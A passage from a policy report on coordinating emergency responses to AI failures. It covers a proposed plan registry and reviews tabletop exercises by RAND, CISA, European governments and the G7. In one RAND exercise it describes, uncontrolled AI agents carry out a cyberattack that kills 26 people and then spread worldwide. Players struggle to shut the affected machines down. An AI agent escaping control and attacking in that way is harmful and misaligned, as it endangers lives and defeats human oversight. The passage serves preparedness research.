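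Companies that want a narrow range of scenarios, or officials who want more power, could also influence the panel. Independence and rotating membership would only partly prevent this. Many qualified members will have worked for a leading developer or may hope to, so replacing individuals might not change the panel's outlook. Reserving seats for hospitals and other deployers might help more, because they would raise emergencies that developers had little reason to include.

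Another objection is that the registry would achieve little if important organisations stayed out. Mengesha replies that even partial coordination reduces uncertainty among those willing to take part, and that lasting arrangements often start small. Countries or industries could set up separate registries with compatible procedures and connect them later.

The assurance version of the four-developer example gives this reply some support. In that version, each developer thought each of the others 60% likely to suspend, and all four carried on. But if three of them file plans that the others believe, each of the three is unsure only about the fourth, and the 60% chance that it suspends is well above the 30% each needs. Even two plans would be enough, because each developer that filed one would put the chance that both of the developers without plans suspend at 36%.

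This fails if the absent developer is much less likely to suspend. If its chance of suspending is 20%, the other three will carry on even if their own plans are clear. A developer that refuses to file may well not intend to suspend, so its absence could lower the others' estimates of that chance. Mengesha cites the experiment by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues in which an announcement by only one partner helped pairs to coordinate. But the silent partner in that experiment had heard the announcement, while a company outside the registry might not be allowed to read the plans.

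Mengesha concedes that nothing can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, especially if institutions need time to learn. This argument is persuasive for conflicts that arise by accident, such as the hospital's missing reporting line, but much less so for free riding.

### What exercises have found

Exercises already provide some of what a registry would offer, because participants have to say what they would do in a particular emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, and found that developers' safety frameworks took different approaches to escalation. They recommended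 that developers set clear procedures for escalating an incident and rehearse them regularly. The October 2026 American guidance likewise recommends written responses and drills.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour crisis exercises that RAND began running in spring 2025. Players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

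The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and some of those responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. But they agreed on some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

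Players in all four sessions also wanted to shut down the affected machines, but did not know whether the government could do so. A shutdown would need cooperation from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Players said they needed a detailed plan before the crisis, and that the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities that such a plan requires.

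*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different RAND scenario. Players who thought that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence would gain a lasting lead favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Two officials could therefore read the same response plan and disagree about whether there was time to follow it.

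*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model with public weights and few safeguards, which removed much of the governments' leverage.

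The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not test FlowGPT independently and had to rely on whatever its developer chose to tell them. This resembles the hospital example, except that here the organisation waiting for information has the power to intervene. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

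Few of these players could speak for an AI company. RAND's record of the four American sessions lists 17 places filled by current and former officials and 33 by analysts from RAND and other research organisations, with no category for developers. Players in both the American and the European exercises made decisions as a government, so the exercises could show what officials did not know about a developer's plans, but not whether those plans would have conflicted with the officials' own. RAND's wider series has had more varied players, and according to Rich Girven, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had taken part in its 52 sessions across nine scenarios.

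In June 2024, the US agency CISA led a four-hour simulation of a security incident involving an AI system, in which participants worked through how they would share information and cooperate. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency among the participants, but no hospital or bank. Participants concluded that such an incident would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise helped shape the voluntary playbook that CISA published in January 2025.

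The Center for AI Policy's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025) describes an exercise held that same month, in which public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts discussed disruptions to emergency services. Local responders are an important addition because they would have to deal with a failure's consequences even if a developer or national government made the main decisions.

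AI companies also hold exercises in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have been planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event, most likely a large cyberattack. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment. These exercises may improve a company's own response, but other organizations, such as hospitals, cannot rely on plans they have not seen.

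Finance may be one of the first industries to rehearse AI emergencies across borders. The G7 countries completed a cyber exercise for the financial sector in May 2026, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, but officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

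A single tabletop exercise can reveal a gap. If no participant knows who could order a shutdown, somebody needs to find out, however unrealistic the rest of the scenario is. Success is harder to interpret, because participants have already set aside the time and lose nothing if they choose badly. A team that agrees on a shutdown in 20 minutes during an exercise may take much longer at three in the morning, with customers complaining and lawyers on the phone.

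The designers' choices also affect the findings. Smith and colleagues hid the attacker's identity in the first half of their scenario, so it is not surprising that players wanted better ways to identify attackers. They also changed the scenario slightly between sessions. None of the exercises compared players' later performance with that of similar people who had not taken part. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as preparedness rather than prediction, which is a fair description of what such exercises can do.

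### Cheaper steps

Organisations could start with a list of named contacts who can be reached at any hour and have the authority to act. Hugging Face could have used such a list in July 2026 to ask every large developer to check its agents. Organisations would have to keep the list up to date, but they would not have to reveal plans or agree on scenarios.

A shared severity scale would take more negotiation, but it would have shortened the European players' debate about whether they were in a crisis. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control, which is a possible starting point. The scale would still need agreed actions for each level, which the international scale for nuclear accidents lacks.

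Two organisations could also exchange their plans directly. Mengesha considers such exchanges the way to improve coordination that takes the fewest resources, and suggests that agreements between pairs of countries or among developers could be first steps towards a registry. The table compares what each step would do in the hospital example.

| Step | The 96-hour exposure | The regulator's missing second report | Main difficulty |
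|---|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | Unchanged, unless somebody calls early | Unchanged, unless the hospital calls the regulator | Keeping the list current |
| Shared severity scale | Shorter, if serious faults require earlier notice | Solved, if one report of a serious fault is enough | Agreeing on levels and actions |
| Developer and hospital exchange plans | Both see it and can negotiate | Probably missed, because neither knows the regulator's rule | Conflicts that involve a third organisation |
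| Full registry | Reviewers can find it | Reviewers can find it | Staff, funding and honest filings |

Sharing plans in pairs becomes impractical as the number of organisations grows. For each to see all the others' plans, four organisations need six exchanges and 20 need 190, while a registry needs only 20 filings for 20 organisations. Private exchanges also leave each pair unsure what the other organisations know.

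Most deployers, however, mainly need to know what their own developer and regulator would do. A hospital group, for example, could ask its regulator how many reports would lead it to act. When the group next renews its contract, it could ask the developer to commit to a deadline for warnings and a minimum notice period before cutting off access. Such an agreement also carries much less antitrust risk than discussions among rival developers about when to withhold their products.
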